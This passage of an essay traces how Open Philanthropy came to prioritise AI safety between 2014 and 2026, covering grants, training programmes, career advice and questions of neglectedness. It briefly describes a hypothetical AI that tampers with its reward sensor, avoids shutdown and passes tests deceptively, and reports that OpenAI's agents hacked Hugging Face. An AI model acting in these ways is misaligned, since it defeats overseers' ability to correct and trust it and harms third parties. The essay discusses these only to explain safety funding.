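| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left | High |

Only biosecurity and AI had a "High" rating on the sheet. The worst AI scenario was an extremely powerful agent with misaligned values, which the staff thought "highly uncertain but plausible" within 100 years. They used slightly stronger words, "quite plausible", for the worst biological scenario, a synthetic pandemic.

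The staff nevertheless gave AI the same priority as geomagnetic storms, which they considered a much smaller danger. They thought they knew what to fund for storms, but they did not know what would be left to fund in AI after Musk's gift. Their goal for AI was only to keep monitoring it.

Biosecurity came first partly because of how the staff rated the risks and partly because it was readier for a specialist hire, although the need for a specialist was not one of the three criteria. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million within six months. Biosecurity suited a specialist because it involved many governments and agencies and both near and distant threats, while AI seemed too thin a field to keep one busy.

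### The first AI grant

The Future of Life Institute offered $6 million of Musk's money for research and received nearly 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how Lempel reviewed first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that promising projects would go unfunded. After an expert panel judged the finalists, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a fifth of Musk's sum. The institute funded 37 projects on subjects such as learning human preferences from behaviour and keeping AI-driven weapons under human control.

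The competition partly answered the question of whether the field was crowded, since Musk's money had not covered all the good proposals. But the $100 million in applications is a better measure of how much funding researchers wanted than of how much good work needed funding. GiveWell found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

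Open Philanthropy raised AI's priority in September 2015. Interest in the field was growing so fast that the staff now thought it might need a full-time specialist. They hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the grant competition, on contract to study the field, and he later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Karnofsky admitted that the staff had spent too long on the AI grant and could have made more progress on hiring for biosecurity, which they had ranked above AI.

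### The case Karnofsky made in 2016

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it significant time. The commitment was mainly of senior staff time, because few projects were ready to fund. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants but set no target for AI.

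Karnofsky gave his reasons in two essays that May. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident in that estimate, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

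Expert surveys were consistent with this estimate, but he gave them little weight because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three AI researchers who were also close friends. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed the main abilities that AI still lacked and asked how hard each would be to achieve. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

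Recent progress made this easier to believe. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky also argued that his estimate was not a Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. He would have given a lower figure if the list had been longer or his advisers more doubtful. But the list was unpublished, and he did not expect outsiders to find his case highly convincing.

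The 10% was the chance that the technology would arrive, not that it would cause a disaster. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the shallow investigation, that he expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole. He worried about misuse by governments or terrorists and about accidents with systems that pursue badly specified goals. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but that the stakes might still make the risk very important.

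He argued that these risks were neglected because few organisations worked on them, most of those organisations had little contact with mainstream AI research, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. He knew of no other private funder of similar size in the field. He granted that well-funded laboratories might end up doing all the useful work.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the argument that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that today's research would be irrelevant by then. The shorter timeline weakened that argument, and his conversations had convinced him that there were problems to work on now. For example, a system that learns to play a video game by maximising its score can do little harm, but a much more capable one acting in the real world might tamper with the sensor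 that records its reward and try to avoid being shut down. It might find this strategy only after it was in use, so it could look safe in tests. Researchers could start looking for designs that avoid the problem, and even if they failed, the field would have more people who understood it.

To test these views, the staff requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, trying especially to find sceptics. They held 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive but had not thought much about the risks. A few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Berger had found the same weakness in the survey, where a larger share of people refused. Researchers may also hold back criticism of a cause when speaking to a potential funder.

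Karnofsky himself raised the risk that he was in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. The social ties were close. GiveWell disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, that MIRI's former director now worked for GiveWell, and that one applicant in the 2015 competition was a paid adviser. An expert panel chose the winning projects, which limited favouritism among applicants, but it had no say in whether Open Philanthropy should make AI a priority.

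### Which criteria changed?

AI safety was still a very small field in 2016, but it was less neglected than when Berger had ranked it third. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had each had about $1 million a year, and the institute also studied other risks. If the field's spending was about $2 million, an extra $1 million would have raised it by 50%. The 2015 competition added $2 million a year from Musk, after which the same sum would raise spending by only 25%. Under the formula 80,000 Hours uses, that change alone would halve the good done per extra dollar.

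AI risk rated higher on importance mostly because Karnofsky became more confident that it mattered. Berger had already accepted that powerful agents could conceivably cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, and then came to expect transformative AI sooner. The reception of Bostrom's book and the conference are reasonable evidence that experts had no decisive rebuttal. The evidence for the shorter timeline is weaker, because much of it came from private discussions among a few friends.

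Tractability changed the most of the three criteria. It had been the main objection to prioritizing AI, and Karnofsky now called it "reasonable". The grant competition showed that capable researchers would take the money, and his advisers could name specific problems to work on. But nobody had yet shown that solving those problems would make advanced AI safer, so his announcement that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on all three criteria overstated its tractability. None of these steps produced the rigorous public assessment that Berger had wanted.

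In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described his own shift from sceptic to advocate as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. He does not say that Berger's ranking contributed. The inquiry into AI began in January 2014, five months before Berger's post. In his longer account, Karnofsky cites the post only for the note in which he disagreed with Berger.

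## What followed in funding and careers, 2016 to 2026

In 2014, Berger guessed that AI would get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering, if Open Philanthropy took it up at all. That still seemed possible in January 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $16 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, its largest biosecurity grant to that point. Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. By 2024, Open Philanthropy was committing more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity.

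### The money

Published figures for AI safety funding differ in what they include. The narrowest covers only technical AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. Open Philanthropy more than tripled its grants for this research between 2024 and 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). A larger total, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), also includes security work and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). An outside tally of AI safety funders relies on Open Philanthropy's published grants.

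| What the figure counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety grants | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| AI safety grants, outside estimate | – | $400 million | $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity grants | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

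The three AI rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. In August 2026, Open Philanthropy committed $352 million to the work in the second row, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than it spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

Biosecurity funding has grown quickly too. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* put that year's likely total at more than $100 million, and the total had passed $150 million by September. Berger's first and third choices now partly overlap, because some of this money also goes to dangers from AI. The biosecurity team wants to fund tests of whether AI models can help experts make new pathogens.

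AI grants grew unevenly. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded to a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that the staff had looked for projects they were missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. By early 2025, the staff thought that more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and skilled people more than ideas.

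Other funders are much smaller, but they are catching up. For 2025, the outside tally lists $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. Open Philanthropy gave over 70% of the tally's 2025 total of about $550 million, and its share falls to about 56% of the 2026 total of about $1.8 billion. The 2026 figures are rough, since Longview's $350 million is a doubled half-year total and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate from its announced plans.

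### Training and jobs

When the field was very small, Open Philanthropy spent much of its AI money on training people and starting research centres. Berger's main example in the letter is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer course to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. The programme's first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff.

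MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at large AI companies and government institutes.

That percentage includes people who would have entered the field without MATS, which accepts at most one applicant in 14 and so can choose people who are already able and determined. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have entered the field anyway, MATS changed the careers of 30 people rather than 80. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of how many careers MATS changed.

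Open Philanthropy also pays for many of the jobs that such people take. Some fellows train inside the funder. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers places as junior grantmakers who help lead grant investigations and shape future calls for proposals. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

Still, the early grant probably mattered a great deal, because a student project without permanent staff would have struggled to grow without it. Julian Hazell, an AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, claims more broadly that funders like his have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise exist (Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). He is judging his own employer, but the claim is believable for a field that had almost no other funders.

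### Career advice

80,000 Hours applies to careers the same three criteria that Open Philanthropy applies to grants. It has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic, and it now considers the challenges of advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity (*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*). It expects AI that can replace people in the most valuable kinds of work to transform society very quickly, perhaps within years. People could then lose control of AI systems, or a small group could use them to seize power.

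It also cites better evidence about expert opinion than Berger had. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The survey Berger distrusted in 2014 had 29 respondents. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no consensus. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%, which is still 380 times the asteroid risk in Berger's post.

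The criteria do not lead everyone to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* describes those risks as large and plausibly both neglected and tractable. Someone choosing between the two fields also has to consider personal fit, meaning how well they would do the work. A dollar buys the same research whoever gives it, but a virologist might achieve five times as much in biosecurity as in AI safety. If AI safety were twice as pressing, that virologist would still do two and a half times as much good in biosecurity. Donors can also split their money between causes and change course the next year, while someone choosing a career has to spend years building skills that may not transfer.

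80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to spend because so few people can assess grants. Hazell estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that is right, one more good grantmaker is worth far more to the field than one more donor of ordinary means.

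MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants. The field seems to have plenty of beginners but to lack founders, managers and experienced researchers. Critics have complained that organisations announce a desperate need for staff and then reject thousands of able people. Open Philanthropy replied that it does hire recent graduates, but only as many as its experienced staff can manage. One reader pointed out that the graduates it gave as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford. The reported shortage of staff therefore does not mean that a beginner will find a job.

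The career advice also shouldn't count as independent support for the funder's priorities. 80,000 Hours discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, and a former Open Philanthropy employee wrote its guide to grantmaking.

### How much did the 2014 post cause?

Very little of the growth in AI funding can be traced to Berger's post. In the months after it appeared, Open Philanthropy's staff followed Berger's ranking and had Lempel study biosecurity and geoengineering in more depth than AI. If they had kept to that ranking, AI would have remained third.

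Karnofsky said he changed his mind and came to take the risk more seriously largely because of the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's conference. Even without the post, he would still have had his interest in AI and an inquiry already under way.

Several decisions also came between the post and today's spending. Karnofsky made AI a major priority in 2016. From 2019, a research team examined the beliefs behind that priority, which one of the team's leaders summarises as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The team asked when transformative AI would arrive, how quickly it would change the world, how large the change would be and whether it would be harmful. The steep rise in grants came later, after staff had watched AI models improve.

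The post is more likely to have influenced biosecurity funding, since Berger ranked biosecurity first and it was still first in March 2015. The Johns Hopkins grant followed less than two years later. But the staff had studied biosecurity before he wrote the post, and they might have made the same decision from that research without publishing a ranking. As for careers, 80,000 Hours attributes its view of AI to more than a decade of its own research.

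Later recollections have made the 2014 comparison look more prescient than it was. In a 2017 essay, an Open Philanthropy staff member recalled biosecurity and AI as the study's results and left out geoengineering, which had come second.

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger, now its chief executive, links to the 2014 post and admits that he was at first sceptical that AI work was "as important or tractable" as his colleagues thought. He spent most of the intervening years on US policy and global health. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it continued. He now thinks that people who expected powerful AI soon have made much better predictions than he has, though he notes that extending past trends in this way can also feed financial bubbles.

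Fast progress in AI supports Karnofsky's side of his 2014 disagreement with Berger on one point, how soon the danger might arrive. It does not settle whether safety research can do much to reduce that danger. Berger can point to a larger field and to influential research, but he cannot tell from either how far the risk has fallen.

### A change in the criteria

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability. It still prefers neglected causes but will enter a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

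It argues that tractability can change, so a problem that looks hopeless in a funder's second year may become manageable by the fifth. Its example is the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, which had almost no organisers when Open Philanthropy began funding it and has since won major reforms in New York and California. The funder picked out this one success afterwards, so it shows that such changes happen but not how often.

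Giving one term less weight has no obvious meaning in a formula that multiplies all three. One sensible reading is that a funder should discount an estimate it does not trust. Suppose cause A is ten times as important as cause B, but B looks 20 times as tractable. At face value, B scores twice as high as A. If the funder thinks most apparent differences in tractability are error, it might replace the factor of 20 with its square root, about 4.5. A then scores more than twice as high as B.

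However, estimates of importance can be as unreliable as estimates of tractability. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. A funder that discounts uncertain estimates of tractability should do the same for importance, at least for AI. The new weights also favour nuclear weapons and volcanoes, which Berger passed over in 2014 because of crowdedness and low tractability.

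### Is AI safety still neglected?

By the standard Berger used in 2014, AI safety is no longer neglected. He thought nuclear security was too crowded at tens of millions of dollars a year, and AI safety may receive $1.8 billion in 2026.

If the field spent about $4 million a year after Musk's gift in 2015, an extra $1 million raised its spending by 25%. In 2026 the same sum raises it by less than 0.06%. By the formula, an extra dollar now does about 1/450 as much good as it did then, all else equal. The true fall is probably smaller, because researchers can now run experiments on powerful models that did not exist in 2015, and because some of the first money in a tiny field goes to setting up organisations. But these differences would have to be very large to cancel out a factor of 450.

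80,000 Hours nevertheless calls AI risk severely neglected, mainly because so few people work on it. It cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and estimates that a few thousand work on the most important risks, including people outside self-described AI safety organisations. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

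In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Open Philanthropy's staff suggest that most activities that would improve the outcome of AI development have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. Their examples include policy work in important countries that the field has overlooked and software to protect AI companies from theft. In September 2026 the funder launched a search for founders to take on problems "that no one owns" (Coefficient Giving, *Project Tailwind*).

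A large funder is offering to pay for work in these gaps and cannot find people to do it, so the gaps are informative even though any field has empty parts if divided finely enough, as Corliss complained about geoengineering in 2014. AI safety is therefore much less neglected for a donor with $1 million than for someone who could start and run one of the missing organisations.

### Reliance on one main funder

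When one organisation provides most of a field's money, its mistakes and delays affect everyone in the field. Favaloro's shortage of grantmakers held back technical AI safety because few other funders could make up the difference. Critics ask why Open Philanthropy does not copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away millions with help from evaluators hired for a month or two. They can name established organisations that could each use another $10 million.

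Open Philanthropy replies that a good organisation may have unmet needs for several reasons. It may want money from other sources, its next project may fall below the funder's standard, or staff may not have examined its request yet. The staff also spend much of their time finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. That explains part of the delay, but relying on one small group of staff also leaves good requests waiting. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its work, although it had reduced the approval needed for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator.

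A dominant funder also influences which ideas and experts a field takes seriously. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) draw on interviews and documents to argue that effective altruists use rankings and grants to reshape whole fields of expertise. One interviewee said the movement's main advocates for particular causes had no academic or professional background in them. Open Philanthropy says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its AI grants across different approaches. That should protect the field from one mistaken research plan, but the same staff still choose which approaches to fund.

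More donors would help. In 2025, Open Philanthropy directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, over twice as much as the year before. But it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so new donors do not always make independent judgements about what to fund.

Much of the new money may come from AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic went public in November. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in that report, the company's pledge would be worth about $75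 billion, though much of it may go to causes other than AI safety.

Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees, and its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is already tied to AI. If so, a fall in AI share prices could hurt most of the field's big donors at once.

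One person Chen consulted replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is true if share prices fall because the technology disappoints. But Chen notes that a government might shut down one AI company in favour of another. Dangerous systems could then keep improving while the money to study them disappeared. Safety organisations would be better protected if donors sold some of their shares early and paid multi-year grants in cash.
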